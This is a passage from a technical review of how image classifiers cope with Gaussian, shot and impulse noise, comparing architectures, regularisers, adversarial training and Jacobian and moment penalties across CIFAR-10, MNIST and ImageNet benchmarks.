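Averaging accuracy over five severities can hide large differences between them. The CLIP-based classifier of Zhang and colleagues, tested at the same five Gaussian noise strengths as CIFAR-10-C, has an accuracy of 94.8% on clean images and 81%, 67%, 54%, 46% and 40% at severities 1 to 5, an average of 58% over the five. Accuracy falls by about 3.5 points for each 0.01 increase in σ up to severity 1, and by about 7 points after that. The slower initial fall agrees with the linear formula, in which noise has little effect on an image until σ is a sizeable fraction of the distance to the boundary.

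The formula's simplest form, which assumes a single flat boundary, doesn't fit the figures for severities 4 and 5. Noise can push at most half of an image's noisy copies across such a boundary, because half of all random changes point away from it. Accuracy should then stay above 47%, half the clean figure, but it drops to 46% and 40%. With ten classes, several boundaries surround each image and their errors add up. Noise can also push a network's internal values systematically towards one class, much as salt-and-pepper noise shifts a linear classifier's average score. The flat-boundary model therefore explains the first errors well but is a poor guide to the effects of heavy noise.

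Patel and colleagues plot accuracy by severity only as an average over all 15 corruptions. Their own design, described below, has its largest advantage over the ordinary networks at the highest severities. Two methods that perform similarly at severity 1 may therefore differ widely at severity 5.

### Larger and pretrained networks

The larger network shows no visible benefit from its size in these results. ResNet-50 has 23.5 million weights and ResNet-18 has 11.2 million, but ResNet-50 is 3.2 points worse under Gaussian noise, 2.3 points worse under shot noise and 0.8 points better under impulse noise. Each network was trained only three times, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The comparison may also not hold for better-trained networks, because both trained for only 40 passes through the data, without shifts or mirroring, and reached only about 86% accuracy on clean images.

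Higher accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on noisy ones. The Wide ResNet-28-10 is about 9 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 on clean images, but about 9 points less accurate under both shot and impulse noise. The two models differ in training as well as design, so the drop can't be attributed to the extra width.

Pretraining on a huge collection of pictures, many of which contain some noise, does not seem to help against Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. The CLIP-based classifier loses 37 points on average and ends at 58%, whereas the ResNet-18, trained only on 50,000 clean pictures, loses 24 and ends at 62%. For salt-and-pepper noise, the CLIP-based classifier does better than the ResNet-18. Interpolating the results of Zhang and colleagues to the impulse strengths of CIFAR-10-C gives it an average of about 86%, compared with the ResNet-18's 62%.

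CLIP's input format alone could explain its advantage under mild salt-and-pepper noise, because such noise leaves most of the model's input patches untouched. A fair test of whether pretraining helps would compare the same network with and without pretraining, at the same input size.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence. Its classifier uses CLIP and two other pretrained networks to divide an image into meaningful regions, then adds up the evidence from each region. The errors reported on CIFAR-10-C correspond to accuracies of 54% under Gaussian noise, 57% under shot noise and 45% under impulse noise, all below the ResNet-18's. Two other concept-based classifiers in the comparison did worse.

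These figures call for caution because Eisenberg and colleagues also report a 24% error for their classifier on pictures with changed brightness, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% clean error they give for its strongest version. They may have tested a weaker version or rescaled the errors. The results still show that including vision-language components in a system doesn't by itself make it resistant to noise, but they leave open how the large multimodal models of 2026 would score on the same files.

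Ford and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Dodge and Karam in which people recognised pictures with Gaussian noise far better than the networks of the time did. Those networks predate CLIP, so the finding is weak evidence about current models.

### Designs that average neighbouring pixels

Some design changes have a larger effect than size does, and the linear formula suggests why. Suppose a classifier reads the brightness of a flat patch of nine pixels. If it puts a weight of 1 on the central pixel, ‖*w*‖ is 1. If it puts 1/9 on each of the nine, the score on the clean patch is the same but ‖*w*‖ is 1/3, so the distance to the boundary triples. This reduces a flip probability of 12% to about 0.02%. Clean training doesn't strongly favour the second solution, because both give the same answer on clean patches.

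ODF-Net builds such averaging into the network. Patel and colleagues removed the deepest stage of a ResNet and added a second branch, which detects edges in 16 fixed directions and repeatedly spreads each value to its neighbours. They trained it only on clean images. The ResNet-18 version was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18 by 10.6 points under Gaussian noise, 8.4 under shot noise and 7.1 under impulse noise, and matched it on clean images. The ResNet-50 version gained 16.2, 12.2 and 8.0 points under the same types of noise but lost 1.5 points on clean images.

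The gain may not come from the new branch, since Patel and colleagues didn't test the shortened ResNet without it. The gain also doesn't fully carry over to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the smaller version gained only about 3 points under Gaussian and shot noise and lost 2 under impulse noise.

Cohen and Gilmore's experiments better isolate the effect of averaging. On MNIST, their ordinary convolutional network averaged 76.4% accuracy over the three noises at the five ImageNet-C strengths, and their Game of Life layer raised this to 91.7%. Mixing a local average of each layer's input into its output, with no Game of Life rule, gave between 87.2% and 90.9%, depending on the mixing strength. A simple blur can therefore produce most of the improvement.

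On the MNIST-C files, the Game of Life layer raised accuracy under impulse noise from 41.7% to 83.5% but left accuracy under shot noise at 85.0%. Shot noise adds no stray dots to the background for the layer to suppress, and the damage it does to the strokes remains. On CIFAR-10-C, where no background is uniformly black, the layer raised accuracy by 6.0 points under Gaussian noise, 5.0 under shot noise and 2.8 under impulse noise.

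## Regularisers made for other purposes: weight decay, dropout, label smoothing, mixed images and adversarial training

The training objective, like a special network design, can encourage a classifier to average neighbouring pixels. Researchers developed the regularisers below for other purposes, mostly to raise clean accuracy or to resist attacks, and many standard training recipes include several of them. Whether they also help under noise depends on how they change the network's response to small, independent changes in the pixels.

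### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector *w*:

$$\text{loss}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Weight decay adds a term that shrinks each weight by a small fixed percentage at every training step. A weight stays large only if the training images keep pushing it up.

Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor doesn't make it more resistant to noise, because the margin shrinks as much as the effect of the noise. Weight decay helps only if it changes the relative values of the weights. In the earlier example of a flat patch of nine pixels, the averaging weights have a ninth of the squared length of a single weight on the central pixel, so weight decay pushes the classifier towards averaging.

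In linear regression, the match with Gaussian noise is exact. The expected squared error on a noisy picture is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2 ,$$

so training on noisy pictures amounts to weight decay, a well-known result that Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derive as a special case. If the loss is half the squared error, then λ = σ². A common setting for CIFAR-10 networks is λ = 0.0005, which would correspond to σ = 0.022, about half the mildest Gaussian noise in the small-image test levels.

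This conversion is only suggestive for deep networks. Most of them contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values to a standard spread, so shrinking the filters just before it does not change the output. Weight decay therefore does much less to limit how strongly the network responds to its input.

During training, dropout sets each value in a layer to zero with probability δ and divides the surviving values by 1 − δ, which keeps the average the same. At test time the network uses all its values. Dropout keeps the network from relying on any single value, but most networks apply it to hidden layers, so it may not prepare them for salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts individual pixels.

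Wager and colleagues worked out what dropout does when it acts on the inputs of a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. To a good approximation, it adds the penalty

$$\frac12\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2 ,$$

where *x*ᵢⱼ is input *j* of example *i* and *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability for that example. For Gaussian noise, σ² takes the place of *x*ᵢⱼ²δ/(1 − δ). The difference matters for inputs that are usually zero, because dropout hardly penalises their weights. That is an advantage when rare inputs are informative. In a simulation with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones, dropout reached 73% accuracy on examples with an active useful input, against 66% for weight decay.

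On MNIST, the same property should be a weakness. Most pixels are black, so dropout on the inputs puts almost no penalty on the weights for background pixels, where Gaussian noise and white dots mainly fall. Poisson noise is different because its variance is *x*/*c*, and *x* is close to *x*² for pixels near 0 or 1. By this formula, dropping 20% of MNIST's pixels acts much like training on Poisson noise with *c* = 4. Weight decay, by contrast, also shrinks the weights for pixels that are black in every training image. If black enters the network as 0, those weights keep their random starting values without weight decay, because the training images don't affect them.

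There is little direct evidence on weight decay or dropout, as none of the experiments below varies either one alone and reports accuracy under each noise. A usual amount of weight decay does not prevent a large loss of accuracy under Gaussian noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, used weight decay of λ = 0.0005 for every network, and the accuracy of their ordinary ResNet-18 still fell from 95.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 47.1% under the Gaussian noise of CIFAR-10-C. The next section includes an MNIST experiment that compares both methods with a Jacobian penalty.

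### Label smoothing and mixed images

Label smoothing changes the training target. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. With *K* classes and a smoothing strength α, usually 0.1, the target becomes

$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With ten classes, label smoothing of strength 0.1 sets the training target to 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's output score and the others widens, whereas with smoothed labels it is lowest at a gap of ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. Smoothing therefore makes the network less confident, but noise flips as many decisions as before if the gap and the scores' sensitivity to pixel changes shrink in the same proportion.

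Mixup blends two training pictures, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2,\qquad \tilde y=a\,y_1+(1-a)\,y_2 ,$$

with a new random share *a* between 0 and 1 for each blend. The outputs then have to change gradually between one picture and another, which discourages abrupt responses. From the first picture's point of view, the second is a disturbance of every pixel. On CIFAR-10, a blend with *a* = 0.72 has the same average squared change as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. But photographs are smooth, so neighbouring pixels change together, whereas noise changes each one independently. Mixup may therefore leave the network sensitive to exactly the fine-grained patterns that noise produces.

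Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the label. With a mask *M* that is 0 inside the square and 1 elsewhere, the training picture is *M* ⊙ *x*, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. CutMix fills the square from another picture instead and mixes the labels by area:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_1+(1-M)\odot x_2,\qquad \tilde y=a\,y_1+(1-a)\,y_2 ,$$

where *a* is the share of the area that comes from *x*₁.

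Cutout and CutMix stop the network from depending on one part of the object, so they should help when something covers part of the view. But they leave the pixels outside the square clean, and a network that can't see an animal's head can still recognise the animal from the texture of its fur. The two methods may therefore encourage the network to rely on small details across the whole picture, all of which pixel noise damages.

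### A comparison on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on CIFAR-100 with PyramidNet-200, a very deep residual network. They trained for 300 passes through the data, with random cropping and mirroring unless stated otherwise. For the noisy test, they applied the 75 transforms of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-100 pictures. They don't state whether they adjusted the strengths of the transforms for small images, so it is safest to compare their error rates only with one another.

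The comparison also includes ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the outputs of a network's blocks during training, and adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for a clean picture and its attacked copy. Chun and colleagues reported errors by corruption group for only four networks.

| Training | Clean error | Error over all corruptions | Error on the noise group |
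|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45% | 45.11% | 74.62% |
| Label smoothing | 16.73% | 46.50% | not given |
| ShakeDrop | 15.08% | 44.37% | not given |
| Mixup | 15.63% | 42.81% | not given |
| Mixup, ShakeDrop and label smoothing | 14.79% | 40.32% | not given |
| Cutout | 16.53% | 51.65% | 89.77% |
| Cutout, ShakeDrop and label smoothing | 13.49% | 43.86% | not given |
| CutMix | 14.23% | 49.83% | not given |
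| Adversarial logit pairing | 24.75% | 50.04% | 69.94% |
| Gaussian noise training | 19.49% | 42.01% | 54.63% |

Cutout leaves the clean error unchanged but raises the error on the noise group by 15 points, so accuracy on noisy images falls from about 25% to 10%. Training with Gaussian noise cuts the noise error by 20 points but adds 3 points to the clean error. Adversarial logit pairing has by far the highest clean error of the four networks with a reported noise error, but its noise error is lower than the baseline's.

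Cutout does help when test images are masked in much the same way as its training images. When Chun and colleagues covered the centre of each test picture with a black square, the network trained with Cutout had an error of 27%, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Noise robustness is harder to judge from the overall corruption errors. Mixup lowers the average by 2.3 points, but the gain could come entirely from blur or weather. Adding ShakeDrop and label smoothing to Mixup brings the average below that of Gaussian noise training, but this doesn't show how the two compare on noise.

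The ImageNet experiment fills this gap with a noise figure for every method. Chun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each regulariser, with and without label smoothing. Their table labels the noise figures as error rates, but they must be normalised corruption errors, because the figures for the four corruption groups, weighted by the number of corruptions in each, average exactly to the AlexNet-normalised mCE. AlexNet's error under noise is about 90%, so the plain error rates are about a tenth lower, or roughly 71% for the baseline.

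| Training | Clean error | Noise CE | Clean error with label smoothing | Noise CE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.68% | 78.58% | 22.31% | 77.08% |
| ShakeDrop | 22.03% | 76.13% | 21.92% | 74.47% |
| Cutout | 22.93% | 79.94% | 22.02% | 79.80% |
| Mixup | 22.58% | 73.09% | 22.41% | 65.36% |
| CutMix | 21.60% | 80.88% | 21.87% | 77.01% |

CutMix has the lowest clean error in the table and the highest noise error. Cutout also beats the baseline on clean images but does worse than the baseline under noise. ShakeDrop and Mixup improve on the baseline in both conditions. A standard regulariser that improves clean accuracy can therefore either raise or lower accuracy under noise, even when nothing else changes.

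Mixup with label smoothing has the best noise figure by a wide margin, equivalent to about 12 points of plain error below the baseline. Label smoothing alone helps little, and it isn't clear why it adds so much to Mixup. Chun and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs, so differences of one or two points in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between Mixup with label smoothing and the baseline is probably too large for that.

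### Newer tests, and sharpness-aware minimisation

A 2026 study suggests that Cutout may not generally be as harmful as it was for PyramidNet-200. Wiemann and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 five times with each method. They report the average error over all 15 corruptions and over the 12 that aren't noise. Subtraction gives an error on the noise group of about 75% for the baseline and 77% for Cutout, give or take a few points. On ImageNet-C, fine-tuning with Cutout changed the error under each noise by less than a point, both for a ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Random erasing, which is nearly the same method, also had a small effect in Siedel and colleagues' tests, a gain of 1.3 points on the CIFAR-10-C average. The 15-point loss with PyramidNet-200 may therefore depend on the network or the training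 settings, and it is safer to conclude that Cutout does not help against noise.

The same study tested sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a newer regulariser that has become popular for raising clean accuracy. It minimises the loss at the worst point in a small neighbourhood of the current weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\ L(w+e).$$

Changing the first layer's weights alters its output, just as changing the pixels does. A network that SAM has trained to tolerate changes to its weights might therefore also tolerate changes to the pixels, even though SAM never alters the images.

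For the vision transformer, SAM reduced the error from 80.2% to 72.2% under Gaussian noise, from 75.6% to 67.3% under shot noise and from 79.7% to 70.7% under impulse noise. Clean error fell by only 2.6 points, so most of the gain was specific to corrupted pictures. For the ResNet-50, SAM did not clearly change the error under any of the three noises. That network is a poor test, however, because its baseline error under Gaussian noise was 93.5%, which leaves little room to show a difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured about 71% for a ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy, so something in the fine-tuning or image preparation must differ. On CIFAR-100-C, the implied noise error with SAM is about 77%, no better than the baseline.

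### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training replaces each training picture with the most harmful version of it that an attack can find within a small budget ε:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a small or zero change δ. At each step, it moves δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then brings it back within the budget if it has gone over. For small budgets a single step is enough, and training then takes about twice as much computation as usual.

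The budget can limit either the Euclidean length of the change or the largest change to any one pixel value. Papers write these as ℓ₂ and ℓ∞. With *g* as the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the one-step attacks are

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\quad(\ell_2),\qquad \delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\quad(\ell_\infty).$$

For a linear classifier with margin *m*, the worst ℓ₂ change reduces the margin to *m* − ε‖*w*‖. The length ‖*w*‖ also determines the effect of Gaussian noise, so training against ℓ₂ attacks should help with noise too. The worst ℓ∞ change reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the nine-pixel example, that sum is 1 whether the classifier uses the central pixel alone or averages all nine. Training a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks therefore does not favour averaging, so its benefit under random noise is less certain.

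### MNIST: failure under impulse noise

Mu and Gilmer tested three adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C. Two were trained on PGD attacks, and the third on attacks that a separate network generated.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.22% | 98.26% | 95.20% | 91.21% |
| PGD attacks, first design | 98.40% | 98.05% | 57.47% | 80.06% |
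| PGD attacks, second design | 98.45% | 98.16% | 55.72% | 78.86% |
| Generated attacks, second design | 98.93% | 98.38% | 50.26% | 81.14% |

All three stay at about 98% under shot noise, but score around 40 points lower than the ordinary network under impulse noise. The table alone can't prove that adversarial training caused this gap, because the ordinary network has a different design from the other three, and Cohen and Gilmore's ordinary network scored only 41.7% on the same impulse-noise files.

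Ford and colleagues found the same pattern with other noises. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, their ordinary MNIST network scored 96.9% and their adversarially trained one scored 78.2%. They also tested what they call pepper noise, which they don't define further, with *p* = 0.2. The ordinary network scored 81.4% and the adversarially trained one 27.5%. The adversarially trained network did better only when random distortions shifted the pixels' positions, scoring 93.2% against the ordinary network's 89.5%.

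The proposed cause is a shortcut that works on MNIST because almost all its pixels are close to 0 or 1. The best-known adversarially trained MNIST network, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017, was trained on attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Such an attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so a network can undo it by treating everything below 0.5 as black and everything above as white. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work which found that Madry's network does roughly this.

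Thresholding works well against shot noise. At *c* = 3, apparently the strength used in MNIST-C, about 80% of white stroke pixels stay above 0.5 and become fully white again, while the background remains black. Thresholding does nothing against impulse noise, because the white dots are already at 1. It makes Gaussian noise more like impulse noise. At σ = 0.3, about 5% of black pixels rise above 0.5, so thresholding replaces a faint grey grain with about 30 bright dots per digit.

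This explains the missing protection against impulse noise better than the extra damage, since an ordinary network receives the same white dots. The extra damage may arise because a threshold has to act on single pixels. A first layer that thresholds can't also average a lone dot with its black neighbours, so the dot reaches the later layers at full strength. Neither paper tests this idea.

The result also shows a case where the flat-boundary formula doesn't hold. Small changes to every pixel have little effect on a thresholding network, but completely changing a few pixels can alter its output sharply, so its decision boundary is far from flat. Its resistance to the attacks used in training is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to random noise.

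### CIFAR-10: large gains from small attacks

Photographs contain many shades, so no single threshold can undo an attack without destroying the picture. Adversarial training still helps against noise on CIFAR-10-C. Ford and colleagues tested a network that Madry's group had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. It was more accurate than an ordinary wide residual network under shot noise (82.8% against 59.3%), impulse noise (68.8% against 53.3%) and speckle noise (81.8% against 62.8%). It was less accurate in fog (72.7% against 90.4%) and under changed contrast (77.0% against 92.2%), so its average accuracy over all corruptions was less than 5 points higher.

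Many researchers nevertheless concluded that adversarial training was no help with corruptions. Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier studies took networks off the shelf whose attacks were too large for the purpose. They trained a ResNet-18 at a range of ℓ₂ budgets and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C:

| ε | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 47.1% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
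| 0.01 | 59.6% | 70.6% | 58.7% | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 76.0% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 86.4% | 75.1% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 86.9% | 78.1% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 79.6% | 75.0% | 73.7% |

At ε = 0.1, the best setting for the average, accuracy under Gaussian noise is 36 points higher than with ordinary training, while clean accuracy drops only from 95.1% to 93.6%. This gain is far larger than the variation of a few points that Patel and colleagues measured between training runs of a ResNet-18 under noise.

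The flat-boundary formula explains why such small attacks are enough. At the strongest Gaussian level, σ = 0.1, noise flips the label in 16% of cases if the boundary is 0.1 from the image, but in only 2% if it is 0.2 away. A distance of 0.2 is therefore enough for nearly all the noise in CIFAR-10-C, and 0.2 is also the best tested budget for Gaussian noise. Larger budgets reduce clean accuracy and help little under noise this weak. For tests at σ = 0.3, the best budget is likely to be larger.

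Adversarial training gives its best result on impulse noise at ε = 0.5, a larger attack than is best for the other two noises. This is consistent with impulse noise changing each affected pixel by much more than Gaussian noise does.

ℓ∞ training also worked better with a small budget than with a large one. Average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 82.7% with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value, but was only 73.8% at 8/255, the standard budget in research on attacks. A one-step attack that changes all 3,072 values by 1/255 has a Euclidean length of 0.22, and one that changes them by 8/255 has a length of 1.7. The first length is within the range of ℓ₂ budgets that worked well, and the second is above the largest ℓ₂ budget in the table. The best ℓ₂ network averaged 83.4%, which is higher than the best ℓ∞ network, as the argument about averaging would predict, but the difference is small.

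Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets by their accuracy on the test corruptions, which could inflate the results. When they used the four extra corruptions instead, they got the same budgets for CIFAR-10. A larger network, a Wide ResNet-28-10, also improved with ℓ₂ adversarial training, and its average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 85.5%.

They then extended the attack to hidden layers, adding a small worst-case change to the output of several blocks as well as to the pixels. This method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training, reached 86.0% under Gaussian noise, 88.8% under shot noise and 79.6% under impulse noise. Training took 1.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for plain adversarial training and 0.8 for ordinary training. Adding the method to AugMix raised AugMix's average from 86.6% to 88.5%.

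Training on even tiny attacks lowered accuracy on some other corruptions. At ε = 0.01, accuracy under reduced contrast fell from 76.4% to 72.3%, and at ε = 0.1 it was 63.5%. A network that responds less to small differences between pixels probably also responds less to a low-contrast image, where all the differences are small.

### Larger photographs

The benefit is less certain on ImageNet. Kireev and colleagues trained on 100 of its classes with ℓ₂ attacks, which raised average accuracy over all corruptions only from 47.5% to 48.4%. An attack budget large enough for the stronger noise in ImageNet-C might reduce clean accuracy too much.

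Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent, but their results for noise suggest otherwise. They trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish five groups of animals from ImageNet, with adversarial training based on four kinds of ℓ∞ attack with budgets between 0.005 and 0.05 on the pixel scale. The ratio of accuracy under Gaussian noise to clean accuracy rose from 0.81 for the ordinary network to between 0.91 and 0.96 for the adversarially trained ones. The average ratio over all ten disturbances they tested stayed at about 0.85.

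The average combines the networks' gains on noise and blur with their losses when the experimenters reduced the contrast, changed the colours or shifted the picture. The ratio leaves out any loss of clean accuracy, which Laugros and colleagues don't report for the adversarially trained networks, so the gain in correctly classified noisy pictures may be smaller than the ratios suggest.

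## Penalties on sensitivity to the input

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input pixels by repeatedly attacking it. Adding a measure of sensitivity to the loss takes less computation, and ordinary training then reduces that sensitivity along with the classification error.

### The Jacobian penalty

A network *f* turns a picture *x* into *K* output scores, one per class. Its input Jacobian *J* has a row for each score and a column for each pixel value, and the entry *J*ₖᵢ is the rate at which score *k* changes with pixel *i*. For a small change ε to the pixels,

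$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+J\varepsilon .$$

If ε is Gaussian noise, different pixels change independently and their cross terms average to zero. The expected squared change in the scores is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\sigma^2\sum_{k,i}J_{ki}^2=\sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

where ‖*J*‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The Jacobian penalty adds this sum to the training loss, averaged over the pictures in a batch:

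$$\text{loss}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\overline{\|J(x)\|_F^2}.$$

For a linear classifier, *J* is the weight matrix, so the penalty is the same as weight decay and also favours averaging. In a deep network, *J* depends on the input image and on all the layers, so the penalty still works where batch normalisation cancels the effect of smaller weights.

A small Jacobian isn't enough by itself. Dividing all the scores by ten divides the norm by ten but changes no decision. If the boundary is nearly flat, the distance from a picture of class *a* to the boundary with class *b* is

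$$r\approx\frac{f_a(x)-f_b(x)}{\|J_a-J_b\|},$$

where *J*ₐ and *J*ᵦ are the two classes' rows. The penalty shrinks the denominator, while the classification loss stops the numerator from shrinking equally fast.

The derivation fits the other two noises less well. Under Poisson noise, pixel *i* has variance *x*ᵢ/*c*, so only the columns for bright pixels matter. On MNIST, the penalty also restrains the network's response to the black background, which Poisson noise does not change. Salt-and-pepper noise often changes a pixel too much for a first-order expansion. A network that thresholds its pixels, as Madry's MNIST network roughly does, has a slope of zero near black and white, so it would incur almost no penalty on a clean digit despite its weakness to white dots. Wiemann and colleagues use a second-order expansion of the loss to show that training on noisy pictures implicitly adds related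 penalties.

### Estimating the norm with random projections

Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class, or ten on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) estimates it from a single random combination of the scores.

1. Run the batch through the network to get *K* scores for each picture.
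2. For each picture, draw *K* standard normal numbers and divide them by their overall length, which gives a random direction *v* of length 1.
3. Multiply the scores by *v* and add them up.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels, which equals *vJ*.
5. Square the gradient's length, multiply by *K* and average over the batch.
6. Add λ/2 times the result to the loss and update the weights as usual.

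```
z = network(x)                         # K scores per picture
v = normal(size = shape(z))
v = v / row_length(v)                  # length 1 for each picture
g = gradient(sum(v * z), x)            # keep the graph
penalty = K * sum(g**2) / batch_size
loss = cross_entropy(z, labels) + (lam / 2) * penalty
```

The factor *K* is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/*K* of the squared norm. Hoffman and colleagues omit it from one formula, although their derivation and algorithm include it. With ten classes, omitting it makes the penalty ten times weaker than intended. The software must also record how it computed the gradient in step 4, because the weight update differentiates through that computation. Without this record, the update treats the penalty as a constant, and the penalty has no effect on training.

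One projection gives a rough estimate for one picture. Hoffman and colleagues prove that, for *K* classes, the estimate's variance divided by its squared mean is at most 2(*K* − 1)/(*K* + 2). With ten classes, the standard deviation can reach 122% of the true value. Averaged over a batch of 100 similar pictures, this limit falls to about 12%. Networks trained on MNIST with one projection, three projections or the exact norm had nearly identical accuracy and Jacobian norms.

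The method took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The right value of λ depends on how the pixels are normalised. If MNIST pixels are divided by their standard deviation of 0.31 and the gradient is taken with respect to the normalised values, its squared norm is about a tenth of what it would be with respect to the original pixels. Using λ from another study without its normalisation can therefore change the penalty's strength tenfold.

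### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST digits with each regulariser in turn, using five runs per setting. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a somewhat larger network. The table gives clean accuracy and the Jacobian norm on test images.

| Training | MNIST: clean | MNIST: norm | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: norm |
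|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

On MNIST, the penalty cuts the norm to a thirtieth with no loss of clean accuracy. Weight decay alone cuts it to a seventh, a larger reduction than one would expect in a modern network, probably because neither of these networks uses batch normalisation.

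The noise test added Gaussian noise to the MNIST test digits and clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1. As σ increased, the network trained with the Jacobian penalty stayed more accurate than those trained with dropout, weight decay or no regulariser. But the comparison favours the penalty, because Hoffman and colleagues chose its strength, λ = 0.01, partly by accuracy under this same noise, while weight decay and dropout kept the default settings from reference implementations. A fair comparison would have tuned all three. Stronger weight decay might have closed part of the gap, especially since the default amount already had a large effect on the norm.

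This objection applies less to the CIFAR-10 experiment, which reused the MNIST value of λ. The penalty again improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, both for the network in the table and for a ResNet-18. It lowered the smaller network's clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout gave the best clean accuracy but raised the norm by 60%. Some of that increase may only reflect larger scores, but it fits the pattern seen with CutMix, where a regulariser helps on clean pictures but not on noisy ones.

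On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with the penalty showed no visible gain under Gaussian noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network already resisted such noise well without it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the ImageNet-C results, where an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels about 71% of photographs with Gaussian noise, unless Hoffman and colleagues used much milder noise. Another possible cause is a weak penalty, since the largest λ they tried on ImageNet was a tenth of the value used on the small images. They also trained each network only once.

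The penalty also barely improved accuracy on digits from a different dataset. Hoffman and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on USPS, an older collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 80.4% without a regulariser, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 83.3% with weight decay and 85.7% with all three methods combined. New handwriting moves whole strokes, so low sensitivity to small pixel changes helps little.

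### A formula for the average output under noise

The Jacobian penalty limits how far noise scatters the scores, but it ignores any shift in their average, because to first order Gaussian noise causes none. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, target the average instead. They add a second classification loss, computed on the network's mean output under noise:

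$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)],\,y\big).$$

Estimating that mean by sampling would take many noisy copies of each picture. Alfadly and colleagues approximate it with one extra pass through the network. The first layer computes weighted sums *Ax* + *b* of the pixels, and a ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. Under Gaussian noise, each weighted sum is normally distributed with

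$$\mu=Ax+b,\qquad s=\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i A_i^2},$$

where the *A*ᵢ are that unit's weights. Its mean after the ReLU has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\cdot)]=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)+s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right),$$

with Φ the normal distribution function, as before, and φ the normal density. The method feeds these means into the rest of the network as if they were ordinary values, which is accurate when the later layers are nearly linear over the range of the noise.

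A unit with μ = 0 outputs 0 on the clean picture but 0.4*s* on average under noise. The same effect brightens MNIST's black background when a program clips Gaussian noise, but here it happens inside the network. The regulariser trains the later layers to give the right answer despite this shift.

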